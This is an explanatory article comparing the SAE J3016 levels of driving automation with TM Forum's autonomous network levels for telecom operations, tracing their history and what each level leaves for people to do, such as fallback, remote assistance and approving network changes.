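# Levels of autonomy for vehicles and telecom networks, and what they imply for human oversight

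## Why automation is graded in levels

Levels of autonomy are grades, usually numbered from 0 to 5, that describe how people and an automated system divide a job. People do all of the work at Level 0, the system does all of it at Level 5, and particular duties pass from people to the system at the levels in between. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, publishes the best-known scale, which grades how much of the driving a vehicle's system performs. In 2019, TM Forum, an association of telecom companies and their suppliers, published a similar scale, called autonomous network levels, for the work of running a telecom network.

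Levels are mainly used to make clear what people still have to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an edition of its standard J3016, lists clarifying the role of the human driver, if any, as its first purpose. The levels are also meant to help lawmakers decide which vehicles a rule covers, give engineers a framework for their specifications, and save time in conversation.

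A single car can operate at several levels of automation during one commute. On the motorway, adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, holds the distance to the car ahead while the driver steers. A Level 2 highway assistance feature also steers, but the driver must keep watching the road. In a traffic jam, a Level 3 feature does all of the driving, and the driver may stop watching but must take over when the system asks. At the end, a Level 4 valet feature parks the car without anyone's help. SAE International gives these four features as an example of what one vehicle may carry, and it assigns the level to the feature in use rather than to the car. The driver's duty changes three or four times on the way, and hardly any of this is visible from outside. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, states that "You are driving" when the lower-level features are on, even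 with your feet off the pedals, but that you are not driving when the higher-level ones are on, even in the driver's seat.

When a base station, the equipment at a mobile phone mast, loses power at night, a person or an automated system has to notice the failure, work out the cause, choose a remedy and carry it out. *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the white paper that set out TM Forum's scale, places manual recovery from a power failure at Level 0 and automated recovery at higher levels. A manager planning the night shift can use the level to see which of those steps still need a person on duty.

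### How a telecom network is run

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio network consists of base stations, often many thousands, each of which exchanges signals with the phones in its own area, called a cell. The core network is a much smaller set of computers at a few sites that verify subscribers' identities, track their phones' locations, and pass calls and data to other networks. Fibre and microwave links connect the base stations to the core. If a base station fails, it leaves a coverage gap of a few streets, which neighbouring cells may partly fill, but a fault in the core can cut off a whole country.

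The staff who monitor the network work in a network operations centre, a control room that runs day and night. Equipment sends them alarms, and a single fault can set off hundreds. A severed fibre, for example, cuts off every base station behind it, and each loss triggers its own alarm. The staff have to find the cause, open a ticket (a record that stays open until somebody has dealt with the fault), and then repair the fault remotely or send a crew. They often have to send a crew because physical damage can't be repaired from a control room. Boasman-Patel and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the problems in network faults to passive equipment, such as ageing or bent optical fibres and loose ports.

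The white paper also sorts maintenance by how early it starts. An operator, usually the company that runs the network, can wait for a device to fail and then send someone. It can inspect every device to prevent faults, which is inefficient. Or it can estimate which devices are likely to fail and visit those. The hope is that prediction will cut the work of handling alarms and locating faults by 90%, but the paper reports no trial that reached this figure.

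Much of the remaining work consists of configuration changes, such as new software, a different transmit power, a corrected list of the neighbouring cells a phone may switch to as it moves, or a new private connection for a business customer. Most of these changes are small, but there are a great many of them, and a single wrong one can cause an outage.

Automation can advise the staff who do this work, or it can form a closed loop, in which the system measures the network, decides on a change, makes it and checks the result without a person in between. In a simple energy-saving loop, the system detects that traffic in a cell has dropped at night, switches off one of the cell's carriers (the blocks of radio spectrum on which it transmits), confirms that the remaining carriers can cope, and restores the missing one when traffic returns. The loop would be open if the system only recommended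 the shutdown and an engineer had to carry it out. A closed loop that spans radio, fibre and core is much harder to arrange than one around a single base station, because it needs data from all three and permission to change all three.

Boasman-Patel and colleagues tie their levels to improvements in service. In their table of capabilities, the time to repair a service falls from weeks at Level 0 to minutes at Level 3 and seconds at Level 4, and at Level 5 services "never fail". They give no measurements to support these entries, and no engineer would guarantee that a service will never fail, so the table is probably best read as a description of what operators wanted.

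The telecom industry had an obvious use for a common set of grades, because it had much left to automate and no shared terms for how far each company had got. A 2018 report by the consultancy Analysys Mason, cited in the same white paper, found little or no automation at 56% of providers. A diagram in the white paper shows operating costs at three times capital spending. In December 2018, TM Forum asked 65 respondents from 37 companies what was driving automation, and 42% chose new services that need faster and more complicated responses than manual work can give.

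### From ten levels to four stages

People were numbering the steps between manual and automatic work long before either scale existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot fit to work underwater alone, so the practical course was to give the computer short stretches of the job and keep a person in charge of the whole. In a system then being developed at MIT, an operator could teach a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm turned the nut half a circle and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a certain force, the nut was still on, and the arm turned and pulled again. The operator started the routine, could stop it at any moment, and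 got control back once the nut came free.

Sheridan and Verplank laid out ten levels of automation to describe arrangements that are neither fully manual nor fully automatic. At the lowest level, the person makes the whole decision. At the next levels, the computer lists options and, higher up, recommends one. Around the middle, it acts once the person approves, and one level higher it acts unless the person stops it in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the tenth level, it decides and acts alone, and the person learns only what the computer reports. The levels differ in who chooses, who can refuse and who is told, which covers most of what later writers mean by oversight. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

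A single scale of automation combines different abilities into one number. One system may collect and sort every alarm in a country but have no authority to change anything, while another has no view of the network but can carry out, in a second, a change that an engineer has chosen. It is hard to say which is more automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Each stage has its own degree of automation, so a system gets four values instead of one. The model is meant as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

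TM Forum divides the running of a network into five activities, and four of them line up with these stages almost word for word.

| Four-stage model | TM Forum activity | The same step when a base station loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Awareness | Collecting alarms and battery readings |
| Information analysis | Analysis | Tracing the alarms to the mains supply |
| Decision selection | Decision | Choosing between a remote restart and a repair crew |
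| Action implementation | Execution | Restarting the equipment or dispatching the crew |
| No counterpart | Intent | Stating how much interruption customers may suffer |

It is unclear how significant the match is. Boasman-Patel and colleagues list the five activities without defining them and do not cite the four-stage model. Engineers have long split control into sensing, thinking and acting, so TM Forum's contributors could have arrived at the same division independently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also let the degree of automation vary freely at each stage, while the TM Forum table moves the activities from staff to systems in a fixed order, with execution first and intent last, and assigns a single level to the result. The four-stage model can therefore describe a network with automated analysis and manual execution, but the TM Forum table has no obvious level for it.

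### The descent of the two scales

The SAE levels began as an aid to lawyers. The German Federal Highway Research Institute, known as BASt, convened a group to find out whether German law could accommodate cars that partly drive themselves. The law depended on what the driver was doing, so the group needed to sort the technology by what it left for the driver to do. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, by Gasser, Arzt and colleagues, sets out five degrees in a table dated 6 September 2010: driver only, assisted, partial automation, high automation and full automation. It illustrates each of the automated degrees with an imaginary motorway system. The driver of a "motorway assistant" (partial) must watch constantly. The driver of a "motorway chauffeur" (high) may look away but must respond to a prompt within a certain time. If the driver of a "motorway pilot" (full) ignores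 the prompt, the car brakes to a standstill.

The boundaries between levels immediately mattered in law. *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, published in 2012 and in English in 2013, concluded that partial automation was compatible with the German Road Traffic Code but high and full automation were not, because a driver who fully relied on them would breach the duty of permanent attention.

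An SAE task force was writing its own definitions, on the principle of starting from existing work and changing only what was necessary. SAE International says in the 2021 edition that it "largely adopted the BASt levels". It added supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task, which covers the steering, speed control, monitoring and response needed to drive in traffic, but not the choice of destination or route. It also added a sixth level at the top, for a system that can drive anywhere a typically skilled person reasonably could, and renamed levels to make room for it. The motorway pilot works only on motorways, so what BASt called full automation corresponds to SAE's Level 4, "high", and BASt's high automation corresponds to Level 3, "conditional". Readers comparing German work of that period with the SAE scale need to allow for this difference in names.

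SAE International published the first version of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, on 16 January 2014. The 12-page report gave detailed definitions for only the top three levels. Bryant Walker Smith, who sat on the committee responsible for it, had announced it shortly before its release in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had issued its own classification in 2013, and the BASt degrees were still in use. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an American research consortium, compared all three against five factors of its own in the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* and found that SAE's fitted best. The international association of vehicle manufacturers, which had adopted the BASt levels, aligned them with J3016 and added a sixth level. J3016 had grown to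 41 pages by 2021, and Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe how it developed from a common vocabulary for engineers into an account of human roles, and later of fleet operations and remote assistance.

TM Forum's white paper, by Boasman-Patel and colleagues, followed on 15 May 2019, with contributors from Huawei, China Mobile, Orange, BT, Ericsson and Telstra. It never mentions SAE, and its only listed reference is an "AI maturity model", but its wording suggests that it drew on SAE's. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a short free summary of the first J3016, offers a "harmonized classification system and supporting definitions" and lists six aims. The white paper offers the same thing in the same words and lists five aims, four of which match SAE's and appear in the same order: to identify six levels from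 "no automation" to "full automation", to base them on "functional aspects of technology", to describe "categorical distinctions" for a "step-wise progression", and to educate a wider community about "what role (if any)" people have at each level. The last of these replaces "drivers" with "operators", "the dynamic driving task" with "the dynamic network operations task", and "driving automation system" with "network automation system". The upper levels also have the same names (partial, conditional, high and full).

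The two documents agree so closely that the telecom one almost certainly derives from the SAE summary, whether its contributors copied from it directly or from another text that had already adapted it. The telecom document leaves out two of SAE's aims. One was consistency with current industry practice, of which telecom had little in 2019. The other was to eliminate confusion and be useful across disciplines, including law.

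Replacing "drivers" with "operators" makes the borrowed sentence about the role of operators ambiguous. A driver is one person with personal duties. Elsewhere in the white paper, an operator is a company, while the table of levels assigns work to "Personnel". The sentence can therefore refer to either a technician or the company that employs her.

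## The SAE levels and the division of the driving task

J3016 gives several everyday words narrow meanings, and readers need to know those meanings to work out a feature's level. The current edition dates from April 2021. SAE International and ISO, the international standards organisation that issues the same text under its own number, began work on a successor in August 2023, but it had not appeared by September 2026. At that time, the British standards body BSI still listed SAE International's 2021 text as current but under review.

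### The defined terms

SAE International follows J. A. Michon's 1985 division of driving into three types of effort. Strategic effort is trip planning. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as choosing a speed or deciding to overtake. Operational effort is the split-second corrections to steering and braking that drivers make without thinking. The dynamic driving task includes tactical and operational effort but not strategic effort, so a passenger who types in a destination performs no part of the task.

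The driving task has six subtasks. Two are steering and speed control. Another two are monitoring the surroundings and responding to objects and events, which SAE International groups as object and event detection and response. If there is a ladder in the lane, for example, a person or system has to notice it, recognise it, prepare to brake or swerve, and then do so. The remaining two subtasks are planning manoeuvres and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

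Under SAE's definition, a system counts as driving automation only if it performs its share of the driving task on a sustained basis, which means that it both responds to events and keeps working between them. Automatic emergency braking acts for just a moment, so a car with only that feature is at Level 0, or no driving automation. Conventional cruise control is also at Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to the car in front.

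The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the manufacturer designed a feature to work. It can be very narrow. In one of SAE International's examples, a lorry carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on one prescribed route. The limits of a domain can also be imprecise. A Level 3 motorway feature that needs clear lane lines may get past a short faded stretch by using its map or following the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay faded for longer, it prompts the user to take over. The system determines when conditions have changed enough to require this.

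Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave its domain. A person performing the fallback can drive on, if the car still works, or stop. An automated driving system performs the fallback by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" only for systems at Levels 3 to 5. The vehicle may park on the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or only stop in its lane, which is not always safe. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system may drive well in a traffic jam but have no way to get off the road when its radar fails.

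### Five questions and six levels

SAE International sorts features by five criteria, which work as questions asked in order:

1. Does the system perform either the steering or the speed control on a sustained basis? If not, the feature is at Level 0.
2. Does it perform both at the same time? If not, Level 1.
3. Does it also perform the complete object and event detection and response? If not, Level 2.
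4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a limited operational design domain? If so, Level 4. If not, Level 5.

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and response | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
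| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Listing "driver" under monitoring at Levels 1 and 2 is a slight simplification, because the system does some monitoring too. Adaptive cruise control, for example, has to detect the car ahead to keep its distance. But the driver has to cover the events it cannot recognise, and in practice that means watching everything.

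The table gives the minimum a system must do at each level, and a feature may do more. Some cars with Level 2 features brake to a standstill if the driver appears to stop paying attention. The feature is still Level 2, despite resembling an automated fallback, because the driver has to watch the road. The questions also have a fixed order, so a device that detected every hazard and warned the driver, but never steered or braked, would not get past the first question.

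The first three columns list who does what, and the last covers where and when the system operates. SAE International acknowledges that these are independent and that it combined them into one scale for simplicity. As a result, it is hard to judge how capable a system is from its level without knowing its domain. Driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed, enclosed tracks where nothing else can get in the way. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. A proper description therefore gives both the level and the domain, which SAE International calls a usage specification, though press coverage usually gives only the level.

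A Level 5 system is "unlimited" only in conditions an ordinary driver could manage, so it may pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road. It also needs to cover only its own region of the world. A system able to drive on every road in the United States would still qualify if the law barred it from Canada and Mexico, because that limit would not come from the technology.

### Classifying a traffic-jam feature

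Suppose a manufacturer builds a feature for slow, dense motorway traffic. The feature keeps the car in its lane and maintains the distance to the car ahead, stopping and starting with the queue. It controls both steering and speed, so it is at least Level 2.

The next part of the driving task is monitoring the road. The feature detects lane markings and the car in front, but it may miss a load falling off a lorry or another driver cutting in abruptly. If the design relies on the driver to catch what the feature misses, the feature is at Level 2.

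To make it a Level 3 feature, the manufacturer has to let the system take over the rest of the monitoring and response. The driver then becomes the fallback-ready user and may stop watching the road. This changes only one entry in the table but requires a lot of engineering. The system has to recognise that the jam is clearing and its domain is about to end, detect its own failures, refuse to engage on the wrong kind of road, and keep driving for at least several seconds after prompting the user to take over. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, said in a 2021 interview with SAE International that a Level 3 system also has to manage every urgent situation by itself before it hands over, since it makes no sense to give someone control of the car in the middle of an emergency.

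At Level 3, the user's one remaining duty is to be receptive. SAE International compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the user should feel it and take over, even if the system issues no request, but the user is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror. People may not reliably remain receptive after watching a film for half an hour.

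Suppose the jam ends at a crash scene that the feature cannot handle. At Level 3, the feature issues a request and the user steers around the wreck. At Level 4, the system must be able to perform the fallback every time. The user may still take over, but the design cannot depend on it. A Level 3 version may already be able to pull onto a free shoulder, but that would not help in Wendling's example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. If the system needs the user there, it is at Level 3, even if it can perform the fallback everywhere else. The two versions would drive identically on an ordinary day, so a user could commute in both for a year without being able to tell them apart.

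The same test applies when the person helping is remote. Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, unable to pass without crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. If someone in the operations centre steers it past with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is at Level 3. If she sends an instruction and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is at Level 4 even though it needed a person's help to continue. This was among the most difficult subjects in the 2021 revision, and it has since become a more practical concern. AVSC (2026), a vehicle-safety consortium under an SAE affiliate, published guidance in August on how to train and assess remote assistants for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles.

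### Levels follow the design, not the performance

The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively identify it. Level 2 differs from Level 3 in that the designers rely on the driver to watch the road, and a test shows only what the car did. Even if the jam feature ran for a thousand hours without a mistake, that would not establish whether its designers were relying on the driver to catch the next one. The level depends on the feature's design and the instructions to the user. Poor performance by the feature or the user does not change it, so a Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle remains Level 5.

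Under SAE International's rule, a Level 3 user who falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user, and the feature is still at Level 3, because the role describes what the design expects of her. Likewise, a driver who neglects the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The result is strange in the Level 3 case because the sleeping user can no longer respond to a request, so in practice nobody is available to perform the fallback.

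This is consistent, and the scale would be hard to use otherwise, because nobody could state a feature's level in a manual or a regulation if the level changed when the user fell asleep. But it means that "fallback-ready user" in the table names a role that may go unfilled. J3016 describes systems that monitor the user as most useful at Levels 2 and 3, but it doesn't require them for either level.

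The reverse case is a prototype with a test driver. When a company tests a Level 4 robotaxi on public roads, it may pay someone to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and intervene. Her work looks just like that of a driver using a Level 2 feature, but SAE International considers it incorrect to call the prototype Level 2 because a feature's level is that of its intended production design. Otherwise, every design would count as Level 2 until it was tested without a driver, and engineers could not use the levels to describe what they were building.

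The rule is less helpful for anyone else on the road. A prototype's level describes the future product and does not account for the person now preventing accidents. A city official who hears that a company is running Level 4 cars therefore cannot tell whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

The definitions limit which level a manufacturer can correctly claim. If a feature labeled Level 4 occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it does not meet the definition and is at Level 3. A label can be false because the design depends on a person, but not because the feature sometimes performs badly. However, outsiders rarely see the design. Wendling thought that liability and competitors would deter a company from passing off a Level 2 feature as Level 3. Both of those checks lie outside J3016, and neither does much to stop a company from calling a very capable feature Level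 2, which leaves the driver with the duty to watch.

SAE International also states that J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of how well a system performs. Falling short of the Level 4 definition does not make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe". No level sets a minimum standard of driving, so a feature that performed the whole driving task and every fallback badly would still be Level 4 if its manufacturer had designed it as such.

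The levels are also mutually exclusive, so each feature has only one level, and fractional levels are not allowed. Engineers may not describe a Level 3 feature that reaches a minimal risk condition in most circumstances as "partial" Level 4, or as 3.5. A fractional level would leave the person in the seat unsure whether she has to respond to a request to intervene.

### Why SAE rejects "autonomous"

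J3016's list of words to avoid begins with "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have long applied the word to systems with the ability and the authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. It also came to be used loosely to mean "automated", and SAE International objects that this hides whether a vehicle depends on anyone else. In its view, a car that relies on outside data for an important function should be called cooperative rather than autonomous.

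The other objection comes from law, where autonomy means the capacity for self-government. Even the most advanced driving system follows algorithms and obeys its users' commands, so it has no autonomy in that sense. Usage is also inconsistent. Some people use the word only for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states define it in law as roughly Level 3 and above.

SAE International also discourages the term "self-driving", because it may mean that no driver is present, that nobody is performing the driving task, or merely that a system is performing some part of it. "Unmanned" does not distinguish an empty car that drives itself from one that someone is driving remotely. SAE International discourages the phrase "the driver has control" as well, since "control" has different meanings in engineering and in several branches of law.

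The recommended replacements are precise but awkward. A car that has a Level 3 feature is a "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system. While the feature is on, the car is a "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle". The distinction matters because a person may be driving an ADS-equipped vehicle. But hardly anybody uses these terms, and SAE International has not always followed the rule in its own communications. Its article *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), which announced a new chart for consumers, described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy". TM Forum later used the discouraged word in the name of its scale.

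### Numbers that look like a ranking

SAE International describes its levels as nominal rather than ordinal. It intends the numbers as names, and they don't imply that Level 4 is better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or that it will arrive later. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe objected in 2020 that people read numbered levels as a ranking anyway.

Božović (2026), for example, in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, an explainer for Engadget, takes Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4 and asks what they would need to "be a Level 5". The headline implies that Level 5 is the next thing for a Level 4 car to achieve, but a robotaxi company might never want it. According to J3016, a manufacturer may limit a domain for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management. A service confined to profitable cities would stay at Level 4 however good it was.

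The industry also uses labels that fall between the levels. A Hungarian report, Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026), describes rules from a UN meeting in Geneva that January, under which driver assistance systems may start some manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or overtaking, without the driver's separate approval. Professionals call such systems "Level 2++", although they are legally Level 2. The plus signs make sense only if the levels are read as a scale and not just as names. They suggest that a product has almost reached Level 3, even though the driver's duty to watch the road has not changed.

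The critics seem to be right about how people read the numbers, and the scale itself is part of the cause. In statistics, categories are nominal if they can go in any order without loss, like blood groups. The SAE levels are not nominal in this sense, because they are ordered by how much of the driving task the system performs. Each step from 0 to 4 gives the system something that a person did at the level below, and the names run from "partial" through "conditional" and "high" to "full".

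SAE International has good reason to deny that the levels are also an order of merit. The airport shuttle and the open-road Level 3 feature show that a higher level is not always technically harder to achieve. The levels are also a poor guide to safety. Citing the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, Vezess reports that automatic emergency braking, which is Level 0, is effective, while adaptive cruise control combined with lane keeping, which is Level 2, shows no significant improvement in crash numbers. Even so, the 2019 article on the consumer chart connected the levels with "increased safety and convenience", which is close to the impression the standard disclaims.

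Wendling answered the critics in her 2021 interview with SAE International. She argued that J3016 is a convention and could have been different, but that it is comprehensive and consistent, and that people could not have the argument without its vocabulary. She said there is no such thing as Level 2-Plus, and that marketing people will play with names but technical people know the difference. Above all, she said, J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public", who have a simplified chart.

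Most of this is fair, but the last point doesn't fit J3016, which is also meant to serve "law, media, and public discourse". Wendling volunteered that the chart has a weakness as well. Her committee never found a way to draw object and event detection and response, the subtask that separates Level 2 from Level 3 and so determines whether the person in the seat may look away.

### Labels that name the duty

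One alternative is to replace the numbers with descriptions of what the person must do. J3016 already does this coarsely by calling Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" features and Levels 3 to 5 "automated driving". Wendling said that the committee wanted a very clear line between the two groups. From these two labels, a buyer can learn whether she is driving while the feature is on, but not whether she has to be ready to take over, which is the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

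*Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide to the scale from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, labels Level 1 "hands on", Level 2 "hands off", Level 3 "eyes off", Level 4 "mind off" and Level 5 "steering wheel optional". These labels are easier to remember than SAE's formal names, such as "conditional driving automation", and readers can understand them without consulting the standard.

The pairing is loose, though, and loosest at Level 2. The SAE definitions do not mention hands. Many Level 2 features require the driver to hold the wheel, but General Motors' Super Cruise, also Level 2, is hands-free. It monitors the driver's face with a camera and switches off if she isn't paying enough attention, because it cannot guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. Under the new UN rules, a single system could allow hands-free driving on a motorway and require hands on the wheel elsewhere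 without changing level. Autotypos' *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, a Greek explainer, warns in its Level 2 heading that hands-free does not mean driverless.

"Eyes off" is a better label, since Level 3 is where the user may stop watching the road. But it leaves out the request to intervene, so a user who knew only the label might reasonably think sleeping was allowed. "Mind off" fits Level 4 quite well, because the system performs the fallback if the user does not take over. If she is asleep in a Level 4 motorway car when the motorway ends, the car will park itself. "Hands off" is probably the label to avoid using on its own, because it describes the most visible change in the car but gives the least information about whether anyone must still pay attention.

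Hands and eyes labels could appear beside the numbers, since they give information that the levels lack, but they would also need to state the domain. "Eyes off" is a dangerous instruction without a condition such as "in motorway jams". Wendling expected some kind of icon to appear on the window sticker of new cars in the United States. However, a sticker describes the whole car, and the car from the commute would need a separate icon for each of its four features.

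## The TM Forum levels and the division of network operations

The SAE level of a driving feature depends on how its makers meant to divide the driving task between a person and the system. TM Forum applies the same idea to five activities in running a network: execution, awareness, analysis, decision and intent. Each level specifies whether people, systems or both perform each activity.

### The five activities

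ETSI's *Fixed Network Autonomous Network level definition and evaluation* (2025), a report by an industry group within the European telecom standards body, defines all five activities. The group took its framework from TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks Technical Architecture v1.1.1 (IG1230)*.

A loop begins with an intent, which is a formal statement of the requirements, goals and constraints that a system has to meet. A bank might ask for a link between two offices that never adds more than five milliseconds of delay. A person or a system has to translate the intent into detailed operations and policies, and later check whether the network met it. Awareness means collecting raw data from the network and cleaning it. Analysis means working out the current state of the network, predicting trends and drafting possible responses. Decision means only choosing one of those responses, and execution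 means carrying it out.

TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), the sixth of its yearly guides to autonomous networks, has the following table:

| Activity | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
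| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | System |
| Scenarios covered | Not applicable | Selected | Selected | Selected | Selected | All |

A scenario is one operation in one part of a network, such as fault management in the radio network. TM Forum calls Level 0 "manual" operation and Level 1 "assisted" operation, and uses "autonomous" from Level 2 upwards.

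"Both" means that people and the system cooperate, and ETSI sets no minimum share of the work for either. The term therefore covers an engineer who does nearly all of the diagnosis with the help of a log viewer, as well as one who only confirms what the system has found.

### One fault at six levels

Suppose a radio site goes offline at 3 a.m. because a software process on its base station has frozen, and a remote restart would restore it. ETSI describes fault handling at each level for optical transport networks, the fibre links that carry traffic between sites, and most of that description also applies to a radio site.

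At Level 0, subscribers who lose their signal are the first to notice a fault. After they complain, an engineer goes to the equipment, queries it, works out the cause, chooses a remedy, restarts the station and checks that calls go through.

At Level 1, technicians periodically inspect the network with tools that provide alarms, performance data and logs, so they may find the dead site before anyone complains. They still compare these records, diagnose the fault and decide on a restart themselves, then use a tool to carry it out step by step.

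At Level 2, the system collects the alarms and flags a probable fault, and an engineer works out which services are affected. The system can show her a diagram of the related alarms, but she locates the cause. The system then suggests a restart. If she agrees, she triggers the restart, the system performs it, and she triggers a test to check whether the site has recovered.

At Level 3, the system also correlates the alarms, using rules that engineers have configured, and lists the affected services and possible causes. The engineer confirms the diagnosis. The system recommends a remedy, she decides on the repair and triggers it, and the system checks the result without a further command.

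At Level 4, the system locates the frozen process, compares remedies in a simulation, chooses the restart, performs it and verifies that service is back. ETSI specifies that equipment at this level collects performance readings every few seconds or milliseconds, compared with every 15 minutes or 24 hours at Levels 2 and 3. With these more frequent readings, the system may spot trouble before the site fails. People still specify which area to monitor and how broadly.

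At Level 5, the system takes over that last task too. ETSI describes all maintenance at this level together, as full automation with AI models that keep learning while in use. It doesn't explain where the maintenance goals would then come from.

Up to Level 4, someone would still have to visit a broken amplifier, however well the system had diagnosed the fault. At Level 5, TM Forum assigns such visits to robots, though only "in principle".

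The Level 3 case differs sharply from Level 3 on the SAE scale, though both levels are called "conditional". A Level 3 driving feature brakes for an obstacle by itself, while in ETSI's account the radio site stays down until the engineer gives the order. ETSI still lists execution as the system's job from Level 2, so "system" in that row must mean that the system does the work once told to.

### What changed between 2019 and 2024

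The 2019 and 2024 tables each assign five activities at six levels, and 28 of the 30 entries are the same. The two that differ are awareness at Level 1 and analysis at Level 2. Boasman-Patel and colleagues assigned both to people in 2019, but the 2024 table lists them as shared between people and systems.

This small change gives analysis and decision separate roles. In 2019 the two rows were identical at every level. In July 2020, TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks – Business requirements & architecture*, the first version of its guide IG1218, kept the 2019 entries and merged the two rows without losing information. Since the revision, the two rows have differed at Level 2, where the system helps find the cause of a fault but a person alone chooses the remedy.

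The revision also spreads the transfer of work more evenly. The steps to Levels 1, 2 and 3 now change two entries each, and the step to Level 4 changes three. Before the revision, the step to Level 3 changed as many entries as the step to Level 4.

TM Forum rewrote the descriptions of the levels more thoroughly than the table:

| Level | 2019 description | 2024 description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performs a repetitive subtask as configured in advance | The same, with an online record that staff can trace |
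| 2 | Closed loops for certain units, using an AI model | Closed loops for specific units, using statically configured rules |
| 3 | Adapts to its surroundings in certain domains, with intent-based closed loops | The same adaptation, with closed loops that use dynamically programmable policies |
| 4 | Predictive or active closed loops across domains | The same, using AI modelling and continuous learning |
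| 5 | Closed loops across services, domains and the whole lifecycle | The same, including partners' domains, using "cognitive self-adaptation" |

A domain here is a part of the network that can run as a unit, such as the radio network or the core. Monitoring best illustrates the difference between a static rule and a dynamic policy. In ETSI's examples, a Level 2 system reports a problem when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, while at Level 3 the threshold can change. A fixed threshold cannot account for the fact that traffic that would be alarming on a Tuesday night may be normal during a football match.

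AI has therefore moved from Level 2 to Level 4, and intent has disappeared from the description of Level 3. Both changes bring the wording closer to the table. In the 2019 description, a Level 2 network had closed loops, which run without a person in between, even though the table assigned all analysis and decisions to people. That is very hard to reconcile with an AI model that works out what to do, but easier with a static rule, because an engineer can make the decision when she writes the rule and leave the system to apply it. The 2019 description also based Level 3 loops on intent, while the table left intent entirely to people.

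The 2024 description of Level 2 drops the 2019 requirement for an AI model but requires some of the analysis to be automated. A loop that uses a fixed threshold to switch off one of a cell's carriers when traffic falls at night therefore fits the 2024 description but not the 2019 one. A network whose staff still do all of the analysis could satisfy the 2019 table at Level 2 but would now fall short. Two operators that report Level 2 may mean different things unless they say which edition they used.

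TM Forum seems to have changed the table before the descriptions. ETSI credits both to IG1230, and it prints the revised table entries beside the old descriptions, which say that Level 2 uses an AI model. As a result, in April 2025 ETSI's new report still described Level 2 as using an AI model, while TM Forum's latest guide said it used static rules.

The July 2020 guide added a third version of the boundary, in a row for how much of a customer's service the automation covers. A closed loop confined to a single network element, such as one base station, could be at most Level 1, and Level 4 required loops covering the full lifecycle of selected services. In the use-case table by Boasman-Patel and colleagues, however, closed-loop control of a single element is the typical feature of Level 2. A base station that restarts itself could therefore be at Level 1 or Level 2, depending on whether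 the assessor was grading the service it supports or the operation itself.

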